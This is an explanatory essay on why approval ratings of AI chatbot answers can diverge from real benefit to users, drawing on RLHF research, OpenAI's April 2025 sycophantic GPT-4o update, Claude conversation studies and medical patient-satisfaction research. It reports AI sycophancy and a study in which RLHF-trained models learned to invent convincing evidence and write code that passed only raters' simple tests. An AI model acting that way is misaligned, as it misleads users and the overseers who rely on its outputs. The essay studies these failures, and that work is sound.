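# Checking whether an AI's help benefited the person it was meant to help

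## The gap between liking help and being helped

People ask AI chatbots for help with everyday problems, such as writing a letter or understanding a worrying symptom. To judge this help, the companies behind the chatbots rely heavily on whether people liked the answers. Whether those people ended up better off is a separate question, which takes longer to answer and requires facts that never appear in the chat. People working in medicine and legal aid have faced the same question about human helpers for decades, and researchers have begun to ask it about AI.

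Satisfaction with help can be much higher than its benefit, as an invented example shows. One hundred tenants use an AI to write to landlords who have withheld their deposits. Ninety are satisfied with the help, and 60 get their money back. Another 100 similar tenants write without the AI, and 58 get their money back. Although 90% of the tenants who used the AI were satisfied and 60% succeeded, the benefit of using it was 2 more recovered deposits per 100 tenants.

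All three figures describe the same help. Forty tenants who used the AI never saw their deposit and only ten were dissatisfied, so at least 30 people were content with help that did not get them their money. And most of the 60 who did get it would have got it anyway. In J-PAL's *Legal Assistance for Unemployment Benefit Claims in the United States*, a summary from a research network that runs randomised trials of social programmes, a legal aid office has clients who will win regardless, clients who will lose regardless, and clients whose result the help improves. If the AI never spoiled a case, the tenants divide into 58, 40 and 2. But help can also do damage, and ten cases rescued with eight spoiled would give the same 2 in 100. (The figures stand for true rates. In a real study with 100 people on each side, chance alone could easily produce a gap of two.)

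Something similar has happened with law students instead of an AI. Greiner and Pattanayak (2012), in *Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance*, studied a Harvard student clinic with a good reputation that represented people in unemployment benefit appeals. Of 207 claimants who had asked the clinic for help, 78 were randomly chosen to receive an offer of free representation, and the other 129 got the phone numbers of other legal services. The offer had no detectable effect on whether claimants won, but it delayed decisions, which took 53 days with an offer and 37 without. About 39% of the claimants without an offer found representation elsewhere, so the trial tests the effect of the clinic's offer better than the effect of being represented. Greiner and Pattanayak also warn that they could have missed a small effect on winning.

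Their explanations for the result matter more here than the result. Perhaps people who look for a lawyer are capable enough to win alone. Perhaps the cases were simple, or the tribunal already did much of a lawyer's work, since its officials collect the documents and open the questioning themselves. None of these is a fault in the lawyers' work. Benefit depends on the help, the person and the situation. The same letter to a landlord could help a great deal in a city where landlords ignore tenants and not at all in a city where they pay on request.

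### From the answer to the benefit

An AI's answer affects a tenant's bank balance only if the tenant acts on it. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a study of how to train AI advisers, bases its argument on the idea that an answer's usefulness lies in the consequences of what the person decides after reading it. In the deposit example, the sequence from answer to consequences has five steps.

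| Link | In the deposit example | Who can observe it | When |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer | The AI drafts a letter | The tenant and the AI company | At once |
| Rating | The tenant presses thumbs up, or nothing | The tenant and the AI company | Within minutes |
| Action | The tenant sends the letter, rewrites it or drops the matter | The tenant, and the landlord if a letter arrives | Hours or days later |
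| Result | The deposit comes back or it does not | The tenant and the landlord, and a court if the dispute goes that far | Weeks or months later |
| Comparison | What would have happened without the AI | Nobody, for any single tenant; a researcher can estimate it for a group | Once results are in for tenants with and without the AI |

The company can mostly see only as far as the second row. It may learn a little more if the tenant returns to the chat and mentions the landlord's reply, but many people have no reason to. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) makes a related point about harms that build up through repeated use. A slow change in a user's confidence or reliance leaves nothing that can be copied and inspected the way a dangerous answer can. The chat log also omits the other advice the person took and what else was happening in their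 life. If a user grows more isolated while talking to an assistant, their use of it may be a cause of the isolation, a response to it, or both.

Unlike the others, the problem in the last row would not be solved by more observation, because no one can observe what would have happened to the same tenant without the AI. The only way around this is a comparison group of similar people who got no help or different help.

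A rating given at the end of a chat is therefore a forecast. Liang and colleagues define a person's utility as the sum of how good each later moment is for that person, with distant moments counting for less. The rater can't yet observe that sum, so they can only report what they expect it to be. That expectation depends on their beliefs, which the AI has just influenced. Suppose the AI adds to its draft that landlords nearly always pay after a letter like this one. The tenant becomes more optimistic and may give a higher rating, but the landlord is no more likely to pay.

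### Four terms, and two cases that separate them

An *approval rating* is a judgement of an AI answer that the user, or a paid rater with no stake in the matter, gives while reading it or just afterwards. *Satisfaction* is how content a person says they are with the help as a whole, and a researcher can ask about it weeks later. An *outcome* is the person's situation afterwards in the matter they wanted help with. *Benefit* is the difference between that outcome and the one the person would have had without the help.

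People can approve of an answer without believing it. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) compared users' reactions when an AI declined to answer and when it made something up. Users were more satisfied with the made-up answers, and failure to spot them could not fully explain this preference. A person might suspect that an answer was wrong and still prefer it because it was concrete.

In another invented case, a tenant wants to threaten her landlord with a lawsuit and demand three times the deposit. The AI tells her that the law where she lives gives her no such claim, that she will have to pay something for the burn on the worktop, and that she should send a short letter with dated photographs. She presses thumbs down but sends the letter, and the landlord returns most of the deposit. He would have passed the threat to his lawyer and held on to the money. Her rating of the help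 is low, but the benefit is large. Her satisfaction depends on when she is asked, which is one reason to record it separately from the rating. The outcome looks middling on its own because she lost part of the deposit, but it looks good compared with what would have happened if she had sent the threat.

The second tenant gets a warm, well-written letter and is delighted with it, but his landlord had already arranged the payment before the letter arrived. The approval rating, his satisfaction and the outcome are all as good as they could be, yet the letter did not benefit him. No questionnaire given to him alone could reveal this, because he doesn't know the payment had already been arranged.

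Whether a feeling counts as an outcome depends on what the person wanted help with. If someone turns to a chatbot for comfort after a bereavement, how they feel next month is the outcome. Only they can report it, and medicine has developed tested questionnaires for such reports, called patient-reported outcome measures. As Li and colleagues stress, a change in how someone thinks or acts is not in itself a harm, because advice is often meant to change those things.

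There is growing evidence that how much people like an AI's help can differ from how much it benefits them. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had people draft emails and revise them with feedback from an AI. People were less satisfied with an AI instructed to put accuracy first than with more agreeable versions, but their finished emails were of about the same quality. *Sycophancy* is an AI's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) found that feeling understood by a sycophantic AI largely lacked the wider benefits that usually come with feeling understood by other people.

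### How ratings train AI models

Developers train models on approval ratings, so the next model tends to do more of whatever raters like.

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that first learns to continue text. This makes it fluent but not very useful. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows a model at this stage completing the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplied the right name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida and a treaty on plant varieties. A model with further training answered in two sentences and stopped.

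Much of that difference comes from *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which means training a model to produce answers that people, or a model predicting people's choices, rate highly. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described the version that OpenAI used for its InstructGPT models. About 40 contractors wrote sample answers, which the language model learned to imitate. The contractors then ranked sets of four to nine answers to the same request. From these rankings the team trained a separate *preference model* (many papers call it a reward model), which gives any answer a score. The gap between two scores determines the predicted chance that a contractor would prefer answer A to answer B:

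P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and an answer that leads by one point has about a 73% chance of being preferred. In the last step, the language model wrote answers to new requests, the preference model scored them, and training adjusted the language model towards higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. No human had to rate these answers, because the preference model replaced the contractors, who were themselves substitutes for the users.

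Each substitution loses something. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. They had not written most of the requests, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the contractors may have misread what the users wanted. For a while the team also asked them to flag potentially harmful answers, but stopped because this required too much speculation about how people would use the text. In the deposit example, a paid rater sees the letter but has to imagine the tenant, the landlord and the money.

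Raters' choices also depend on what their employer asks them to look for. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), from the AI company Anthropic, crowdworkers saw two responses and picked the more helpful and honest one. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained chat characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger on raters' choices of the more engaging response. Lambert notes that the chosen response can still be wrong, since it only has to be better than the alternatives on the screen, which may all be wrong too.

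Users supply ratings as well. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company added users' thumbs up and thumbs down to the training signals for an April 2025 update to ChatGPT. It also used these ratings before launch, when it gave a candidate model to a small number of users and compared their reactions. Nie and colleagues at Meta used the preference model as their main signal. To help select training examples, they added models that predicted whether a user would give a thumbs up or carry on chatting within ten minutes. On the public site Arena, visitors compare two models' answers and vote for one or declare a tie.

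RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Another part rewards models for answers that a program can check, such as the solution to a mathematics problem. A program can't check a letter to a landlord in the same way, so training for that kind of help still relies heavily on someone's judgement of the text.

### Why developers use ratings all the same

Ratings can be collected much faster than evidence of whether people benefited. The Harvard trial took from summer 2008 to spring 2010 to enrol its 207 cases, and then each case had to conclude. Meta tested eight new versions of its chat model with users between July 2024 and April 2025, each for a week. A developer working at that pace cannot hold each version back until the outcomes are known. Ratings are also fairly easy to give, since telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one.

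Ratings can also be cheap to collect, but they aren't always. According to Lambert, a small contract for paid comparisons costs around $500,000 and may run for six weeks. A thumbs button costs almost nothing, but few people press it. In a chat tool for software developers, *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) found thumbs on about 0.6% of turns and in 2% of conversations. At that rate, about two of the 100 tenants would rate their conversations, and those two might not be typical of the rest.

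Still, ratings carry some information. OpenAI's summary is that "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong", and research on what annoys users supports this. *WildFeedback* (2024) looked for signs of dissatisfaction in users' chat messages and traced about 19% of them to factual errors and 7% to style. A tenant can tell straight away that a draft is muddled, or that its tone will start a fight. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, found that new users of Meta's assistant who gave more thumbs up on their first day were somewhat more likely to be active in their second week, and those who gave more thumbs down were less likely. This is only a correlation, and whether users return is a better measure of Meta's success than of how much they benefited, but it suggests that the ratings are not purely random.

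The best case for ratings comes from InstructGPT. Contractors preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion but had not been trained on feedback. The InstructGPT models also followed explicit instructions more reliably. On tasks such as summarising a given text, they made up information in 21% of cases, against 41% for GPT-3. A rater can catch that kind of error by comparing the summary with the original text, but a tenant rating an AI's advice has nothing on the screen that shows what the landlord will do.

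## Why ratings of AI answers can diverge from benefit

People sometimes approve of help that does them little good, and most of the reasons apply equally whether the help comes from an AI, a persuasive lawyer or a kind friend. Training a model on people's ratings can widen this gap between approval and benefit.

### What the rater cannot check

People often ask for advice because they cannot work out the answer themselves, which also makes it hard for them to judge the answer they get. A tenant can tell whether an AI's explanation of deposit law is clear, but to check whether it is correct she would have to read the law herself, which she was trying to avoid by asking.

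Checking an AI's answer is hard even with the facts at hand. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) hired people to check the work of two small language models. Thirty-five experienced readers got a passage of several thousand words, a question with two possible answers, and a model's argument for one of them, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a model's program solved a given problem, and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements. The readers still got 41% to 43% of their judgements wrong, where guessing would have got 50% wrong, and the students got 31% wrong.

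Even with unlimited time, a rater would still be predicting how things turn out. A letter may state the law correctly and still annoy a landlord who was about to pay. Doctors have long known patients who were satisfied with their care but did badly afterwards. Some AI researchers would rather train models on judgements that people make after they know the result.

### Agreement and confidence

People also like to hear that they are right. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how such agreement affects people in three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being someone whom voters on a Reddit forum had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute. Each then read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of that person's conduct. In the third, 800 people recalled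 a real conflict of their own and discussed it in a live chat with a sycophantic or a disapproving AI.

After the live chats, people who had talked to the sycophantic AI were about one point more convinced, on a seven-point scale, that they had been in the right. They were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise mend the relationship. They also rated the AI's replies almost half a point higher for quality, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. Many described the sycophantic AI as "objective" or "fair". In one of the experiments with imagined disputes, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Those who thought an AI had written it trusted it less and rated it lower, but it influenced them just as much.

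These experiments measured what people intended to do, and nobody checked whether their relationships suffered. They also had no neutral AI, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. So the sycophantic AI may have made people less willing to apologise, or the disapproving one may have made them more willing.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Cheng, Lee and other colleagues added a neutral AI to the comparison. In a three-week study of 1,364 people, participants discussed personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or had no AI conversations. Those with the sycophantic AI found the conversations more helpful and felt better after them. But they ended up slightly less satisfied with their real social contacts than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), though they spent as much time with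 other people and their emotional well-being was no different. The researchers had chosen topics where uncritical agreement could be harmful, such as ending a friendship, so the effect in everyday use may be smaller. In a separate test with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic AI did not lead people to blame the other person in a conflict more than one with the neutral AI. This suggests that the disapproving AI accounted for some of the gap in the earlier experiments.

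The same researchers let 500 people try all three styles without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. So at least some people can distinguish feeling understood from getting useful advice when asked, but a thumbs up doesn't record which one they meant.

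Confidence and length can have a similar effect. Wen and colleagues cite earlier research in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive or wordy. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether advice that people rate more highly also changes what they do with real money. Participants could win £97 in a lottery and decided beforehand how much of it they would give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and some decided without discussing it.

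People rated the AI advisers more than 0.9 standard deviations higher than the human ones for both rationality and trustworthiness, which puts the typical AI adviser above about four-fifths of the human ones. Yet donations averaged £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 with no advice, and chance could easily explain the differences. The experiment shows that people can greatly prefer one adviser to another and then behave much the same after either. It cannot show which advice was better, because there is no correct amount to give.

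The transcripts suggest possible reasons for the high ratings. The AI advisers wrote about 525 words per conversation, compared with 65 for the human advisers, and gave reasons for their recommendations far more often. They affirmed what the user was doing in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the humans. When Maier and colleagues asked the model directly how to split the money, it gave everything to charity all 20 times. In conversation, its suggestions averaged £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90, apparently because it accommodated the user's view.

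In a study of AI sycophancy, Cheng and colleagues found that 11 AI models endorsed people's actions 49% more often than humans did. Maier and colleagues object that most of those human replies came from Reddit, where people go to argue. But the gap was still large when they compared AI with live human advisers, who were ordinary participants in a private chat.

### Who gives the ratings

A paid rater who has no deposit to lose and will never have to deal with the landlord's reply may be impressed by a threatening letter. People with nothing at stake may also be easier to win over. In the experiments on sycophancy, agreement raised people's belief that they were in the right by 1.5 to 2 points when they imagined a dispute and by 1 point when they discussed their own. This is weak evidence, because the experiments differed in other ways too.

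Users who rate their own conversations do have something at stake, but they choose whether to rate. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 563,612 conversations that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. About 80% had a thumbs up, but that figure covers only rated conversations, and the users who rated them may have had unusually good or bad experiences.

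The mix of raters can also shift over time. As models make fewer basic mistakes, users have less reason to report them, so personal conversations make up a larger share of the ratings even if those conversations haven't changed. Sharma and colleagues offer this as one possible explanation for a rise in worrying conversations in their sample. A developer who compares this year's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with last year's may be comparing different people with different problems.

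### What training adds

Ratings with all these faults can still carry information. The trouble grows when a developer uses them to choose between answers. Suppose that

rating = benefit + appeal,

where appeal covers everything that pleases the rater without helping the user. Suppose also that benefit and appeal vary independently, each along a bell curve of the same width. If a developer generates 100 answers and keeps the one with the highest rating, its rating will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. Only half of that lead comes from benefit. The developer has found a better answer than usual, but the rating makes it look twice as much better as it is.

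Ratings diverge further from benefit when appeal is easier to raise than benefit. A model that lacks the relevant facts about deposit law can make its letter sound more certain but not more accurate, so further training on ratings mostly adds appeal. If the certainty also persuades tenants not to check the letter, its rating rises even though it benefits them less.

This is an instance of *Goodhart's law*, the principle that a measure becomes a worse guide once people start aiming at it. Wen and colleagues tested whether this happens under ordinary RLHF. They trained the two models further, then had their readers and students check output from before and after that training, without telling them which version had produced it.

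For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two preference models, one trained on people's judgements of similar answers and the other on visitors' votes on the site Arena. They had too few human judgements of programs to build a preference model for the programming task. In a pilot, the students had typically tested a program with two or three simple cases, so the researchers rewarded the AI when its program passed the two simplest tests available.

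| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong judgements, before and after | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading, judgements of similar answers | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

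The models' answers were hardly more correct than before, but people approved of them more often. With the first preference model, the readers did worse than chance. Lack of effort does not explain this, because the readers used the full three minutes for both versions and the students spent slightly longer on the programs from after the training. The reading model had learned to argue more consistently for wrong answers and to invent more convincing evidence, including statistics. The programming model wrote code that was hard to follow but passed the students' simple tests. One such program passed only 27% of the full set of tests, while the more readable program from before the training passed 58%.

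Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for output that was actually correct. Those models became more accurate, and their mistakes fooled people far less often. Since the training method was the same, the problem was the original reward.

The experiment is now dated. Its models had seven billion parameters, which was small even in 2024, its checkers worked under time limits, and its reward for programming was deliberately crude. Developers now combine human feedback with other material, such as examples that a model generates from written principles. Later evidence from deployed chatbots and their training is more mixed.

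### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals for an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. By OpenAI's account, the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April and began a full withdrawal the following Monday.

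OpenAI attributes the sycophancy to a combination of changes in the update, including the use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and a change to how ChatGPT used its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably made the shift worse, since users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI describes no experiment that would separate these causes.

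User approval misled OpenAI again when it decided whether to launch. The new version did well on automated tests, but none of the tests OpenAI relied on for launches measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the model liked it, while some expert testers thought it felt slightly off. OpenAI followed the users' view, and a week after the release it described this as "the wrong call". The user trial could not be an independent check, because OpenAI had trained the model partly on the same kind of approval.

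OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future launches, and to hold back a model on its testers' judgement even when users reacted well to it. The company said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weigh long-term user satisfaction heavily. Measuring long-term satisfaction would catch some mistakes that users discover later, but it would not show that the tenant's letter made no difference. His landlord had already arranged the payment, so the tenant could stay satisfied with the letter for years.

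### What Claude users approved of

Sharma and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in ordinary use. They call a person *disempowered* to the extent that the person's beliefs are false, their value judgements are not truly their own, or their actions go against their values. A transcript seldom shows this directly, so they had an AI model label each conversation for its *potential* to have such effects, on a scale from none to severe. A conversation would be labelled as having this potential if the AI confirmed a user's unfounded suspicions, or regularly decided for a user what to say to a partner. The label is a model's judgement about a text and does not measure harm, so a person can be unharmed by a conversation that receives it.

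They first applied the labels to 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. About one in 1,300 (0.076%) had severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, and severe potential of the other two kinds was rarer. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development. In conversations that risked distorting a user's beliefs, the AI had usually agreed too readily with what the user already thought and had seldom made things up.

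Some transcripts contained signs that the potential harm had occurred. In 0.048% of conversations users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and in 0.018% they seemed to have acted against their own values. For example, some sent a former partner a message written by the AI and immediately regretted it. Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably too low, because many people would not report back to the AI.

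Among the 563,612 rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential of any of the three kinds had a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was also above average in conversations where users had adopted false beliefs, but well below average where users had acted or made value judgements against their own values.

This fits the idea that ratings fail when people cannot see what has gone wrong. Someone persuaded of a conspiracy theory by an AI thinks they have learned something, and some users thanked Claude for it. The mistake is easier to see when a user sends a message to a former partner and is immediately blocked. But part of the contrast comes from the method, because the labelling model often identified harmful actions by the user's expressions of regret, and people who express regret are unlikely to press thumbs up.

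The higher ratings for "potential" can also be interpreted in more than one way. Each user rated only the conversation they had, so nobody knows how they would have rated a more cautious one. The labels are also rough. Sharma and colleagues found that over 95% were within one level of human judgements, but the scale has only four levels, and this measure counts "mild" and "moderate" as a match.

In a separate test, they examined whether a preference model would pass users' approval of disempowering answers on to a new AI. They used a model to help write 360 artificial conversations that invited a disempowering answer, and sampled 32 answers to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Then they had a preference model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, choose the best answer from larger and larger sets. If it had also favoured disempowering answers, their share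 among its choices would have grown with the size of the set, but the share stayed about the same. This is a better result than the thumbs data might suggest. However, the preference model didn't discourage disempowering answers either, so training on its scores would do little to remove them.

### When the rating is right

Some of the answers that counted as disempowering in that test look like good help. In one of the artificial conversations, a person with a report due at five has not eaten by one o'clock, cannot think straight and asks the AI to decide what they should do. In one answer, the AI tells them to stop, eat something and then work on the report for 45 minutes. In the other, it gives similar advice but adds that they know their situation best and asks what sounds more doable. The grading model marked the first answer as disempowering, but the preference model scored it higher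 than the second. Many people in that position would also prefer the first answer.

Sharma and colleagues accept that deferring to an adviser is not harmful in itself, and that the high ratings may reflect a robust wish to defer. People routinely treat doctors as authorities, and they are usually right to. Deferring can be a considered choice if the person has grounds to trust the adviser and would still stand by deferring after seeing how things went. A thumbs up could come from such a person or from someone who has stopped thinking about the matter, and the developer cannot tell which.

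People don't accept everything an AI tells them. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which people seldom took an AI's moral advice when it came with poor reasons. This caution protects people from arguments they can see are bad, but it would have helped less in the 2024 experiment, where readers accepted wrong answers because the arguments for them looked good.

Ratings are most trustworthy when users can check an answer immediately or have already seen the result. A tenant who asked for a shorter letter can see whether she got one, and a programmer who has run the AI's fix knows whether the error message is gone. For someone who wanted comfort after a bad day, feeling better by the end of the chat is at least part of the benefit.

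## Satisfaction and outcomes in medicine and social programmes

Health services have surveyed their patients for decades, and some hospitals' income now depends on the answers. In the talk *Can patients be satisfied to death?*, Hays (2015) notes that patients' survey answers made up 30% of the performance score that Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, gave hospitals in 2014. Researchers therefore have plenty of data for comparing what patients think of their care with what happens to them afterwards, but their findings conflict.

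### The most satisfied patients

The best-known warning comes from *The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012). It used a national US survey that followed 51,946 adults for two years each between 2000 and 2007. In the first year, people reported how often the doctors and other health workers they had seen in the past 12 months listened carefully, explained things clearly, showed respect and spent enough time with them. They also rated all their health care from 0 to 10. Fenton and colleagues averaged the five answers and divided people into four groups, from least to most satisfied.

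Four of the five questions make up a small *patient experience measure*, a questionnaire about what happened during care, such as whether staff listened, rather than the result of that care. Designers of these questionnaires try to ask about events instead of feelings. The Center for Health Journalism's *Despite benefits, can patient satisfaction scores lead us astray?* (2016) contrasts "Do you like your doctor?" with a question about whether the doctor knows important information about you. The answers still depend partly on judgement, because each patient decides what counts as enough time. Fenton and colleagues call their combined score satisfaction, while Hays calls it patient experience.

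In the second year, the most satisfied group had 12% higher odds of a hospital stay than the least satisfied group, or about one extra person admitted per 100. Their care cost 8.8% more and their prescription drugs 9.1% more. The researchers also had death records for 36,428 of the participants, covering 3.9 years on average. The most satisfied people had a 26% higher risk of dying than the least satisfied, with a margin of error from 5% to 53%. The two middle groups had about the same risk as the least satisfied.

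All these figures depend on statistical adjustment. Fenton and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, race, income, education, insurance, smoking, chronic diseases, self-rated health, and health care use in the first year. Before adjustment, the most satisfied group's total spending was only 2% higher.

Fenton and colleagues suggest a possible cause. Patients often ask for tests and treatments that have little medical value. Doctors agree, the patients are pleased, and a few of them suffer complications as a result. The survey could not show whether this had happened, and the researchers asked readers to interpret the findings cautiously.

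### Whether illness explains the deaths

Another explanation is that very ill people get more of their doctors' time, appreciate it, and die sooner because they are ill. Fenton and colleagues tested this by leaving out the least healthy people, about a sixth of the sample. If illness explained the result, the gap should have shrunk, but it grew to 44%.

Hays and others were not persuaded. Xu, Buta and colleagues, including Hays, reanalysed the same data in *Methodological Considerations When Studying the Association between Patient‐Reported Care Experiences and Mortality* (2015). They separated deaths that good medical care can prevent from deaths it cannot, such as those from advanced pancreatic cancer. They also accounted for changes in people's answers after a year and examined each of the five questions individually. The p-value in the table is the probability that chance alone would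 produce a gap at least as large. Researchers usually take a value below 0.05 as evidence of a real difference.

| Comparison | Difference in risk of death | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most against least positive group, deaths that care can prevent | 23% higher | 0.32 |
| Most against least positive group, other deaths | 26% higher | 0.03 |
| In the most positive group both years, against the least positive both years | 9% higher | 0.54 |
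| Doctors "always" spent enough time, against less often | 17% higher | 0.03 |
| The other four questions, each on its own | From 2% lower to 10% higher | 0.15 to 0.76 |

Most of these links could be due to chance. Hays argues that the deaths reflect the intensive care Americans receive near the end of life. Hays also argues that the original result was implausibly large, since it would mean that a good experience of care is more dangerous than a major chronic disease.

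The split between types of death is weaker evidence than it looks. The two estimates are almost the same, 23% and 26%, and the first has a high p-value largely because only about 270 deaths were in that category. Harm from unnecessary treatment also wouldn't have to appear among the deaths that good care prevents. The changes over time are a more serious problem for the original study. More than half of the people in the most positive group gave less positive answers a year later, and more than half of the deaths came over two years after the survey, so one set of answers is weak evidence about the care a person had in the years before death.

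Largely the same team as in 2012 studied the question again with more people over a shorter period. *Patient Satisfaction with Clinicians and Short-Term Mortality in a US National Sample* (Jerant, Fiscella and colleagues, 2019) followed 92,952 people for two years each, during which 907 died. When the team adjusted only for characteristics such as age and income, satisfaction had no link with death. When they also adjusted for people's reports of their own health, the most satisfied group had 57% higher odds of dying. Adding smoking, chronic diseases and use of care barely changed the figure, to 59%. The link appeared only in women. Nobody had predicted that difference, so it may be due to chance.

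Jerant and colleagues take this as an answer to the criticism that they failed to account for illness, because the link appeared when they adjusted for health. The most satisfied people reported better health than the rest. *Patient-Reported Outcomes and Total Health Care Expenditure in Prediction of Patient Satisfaction* also found that healthier people in the same national survey were more satisfied.

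But the same pattern could appear if some people rate everything generously, including their doctors and their own health. Suppose two women both describe their health as good, and one also gives her doctors top marks. She is more likely to be a generous rater, so her health may be worse than she reports. Comparing people who report equal health would then make satisfaction look dangerous even if it had no effect on anyone's care. This possibility would explain why the link appeared when the researchers added people's own reports of their health.

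The claim that satisfaction leads to dangerous care remains unproven. An experiment could settle the question, but *Primer on adult patient satisfaction in perioperative settings* points out that researchers cannot ethically assign patients to be satisfied or dissatisfied. Still, none of these analyses found that more satisfied patients lived longer.

### Hospitals with better ratings

Patient satisfaction looks like a much better guide to outcomes when hospitals are compared. *Association Between the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Service Hospital Star Rating* (Wang, 2018) examined 3,076 US hospitals rated from one to five stars based entirely on patients' reports of their experience. Among patients with a heart attack, heart failure or pneumonia, 9.8% died within 30 days at five-star hospitals and 11.2% at one-star hospitals, after adjustment for age, sex and other illnesses. Readmission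 rates were also lower at five-star hospitals, at 18.7% against 22.9%. Both rates fell with every extra star.

Five-star hospitals, however, tend to be small, and many are in rural towns. *Comparison of Services Available in 5 Star and Non–5 Star Patient Experience* (2019) found that 8% of five-star hospitals offered procedures to open blocked heart arteries, compared with 54% of other hospitals, and that 24% had a neurology service, compared with 70%. Patients with complicated conditions often have to go elsewhere. Wang adjusted for hospital characteristics and patients' recorded illnesses, which should remove some of this difference, but two people with the same diagnosis can still differ in how ill they are.

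Hospital size cannot always explain the link between better patient experience and better outcomes. *Association of patient experience and the quality of hospital care* studied 17 hospitals in Saudi Arabia, where larger hospitals tended to have better experience scores. Hospitals with better scores again had fewer readmissions and infections. After adjustment for hospital characteristics, better scores were still associated with shorter stays and fewer urinary infections from catheters.

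Reviews of the wider literature mostly agree. The perioperative primer describes a review by Doyle and colleagues of 55 studies, of which 77% linked better patient experience to safer or more effective care, 22% found no link, and hardly any found the opposite. *Examining the Role of Patient Experience Surveys in Measuring Health Care Quality* (Anhang Price, Elliott and colleagues, 2014), a review that Hays co-wrote, found that patients with better experiences were also more likely to follow recommended treatment. A doctor who explains things well could improve a patient's health in this way. Counting studies gives a small, weak study the same weight as a large one, but the direction of the results is fairly consistent.

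### Why hospitals and patients can give opposite answers

Hospitals with better ratings can have fewer deaths even when, among the same people, the patients who give better ratings are more likely to die. In an invented example, two hospitals each treat 1,000 patients, half of them very ill. At both, the very ill get more attention and so are more often satisfied. Hospital A's staff communicate better and make fewer mistakes than the other hospital's.

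| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Less ill patients: satisfied | 60% | 40% |
| Less ill patients: died | 2% | 4% |
| Very ill patients: satisfied | 90% | 70% |
| Very ill patients: died | 20% | 30% |
| **All patients: satisfied** | **75%** | **55%** |
| **All patients: died** | **11%** | **17%** |
| Deaths among satisfied patients | 12.8% | 20.5% |
| Deaths among dissatisfied patients | 5.6% | 12.7% |

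Hospital A has more satisfied patients and fewer deaths, so it is the better choice. Within each hospital, satisfied patients died more often than dissatisfied ones because they were more likely to be very ill to begin with. Satisfaction did them no harm, since equally ill patients at the same hospital were equally likely to die whether or not they were satisfied.

Sanghavi, McWilliams and colleagues (2021), in *Association of Low-Value Care Exposure With Health Care Experience Ratings*, criticise the 2012 study on the grounds that when the rating and the outcome come from the same patient, anything about that patient that affects both can create a link between them. The same problem arises when an AI developer looks at which users of a single model were happiest and how things turned out for them. Comparing the average ratings of two models, each given to similar users, avoids much of this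 problem.

Averages still mislead, though, when the helper can raise ratings with something that does the person no good.

### Antibiotics, opioids and unnecessary tests

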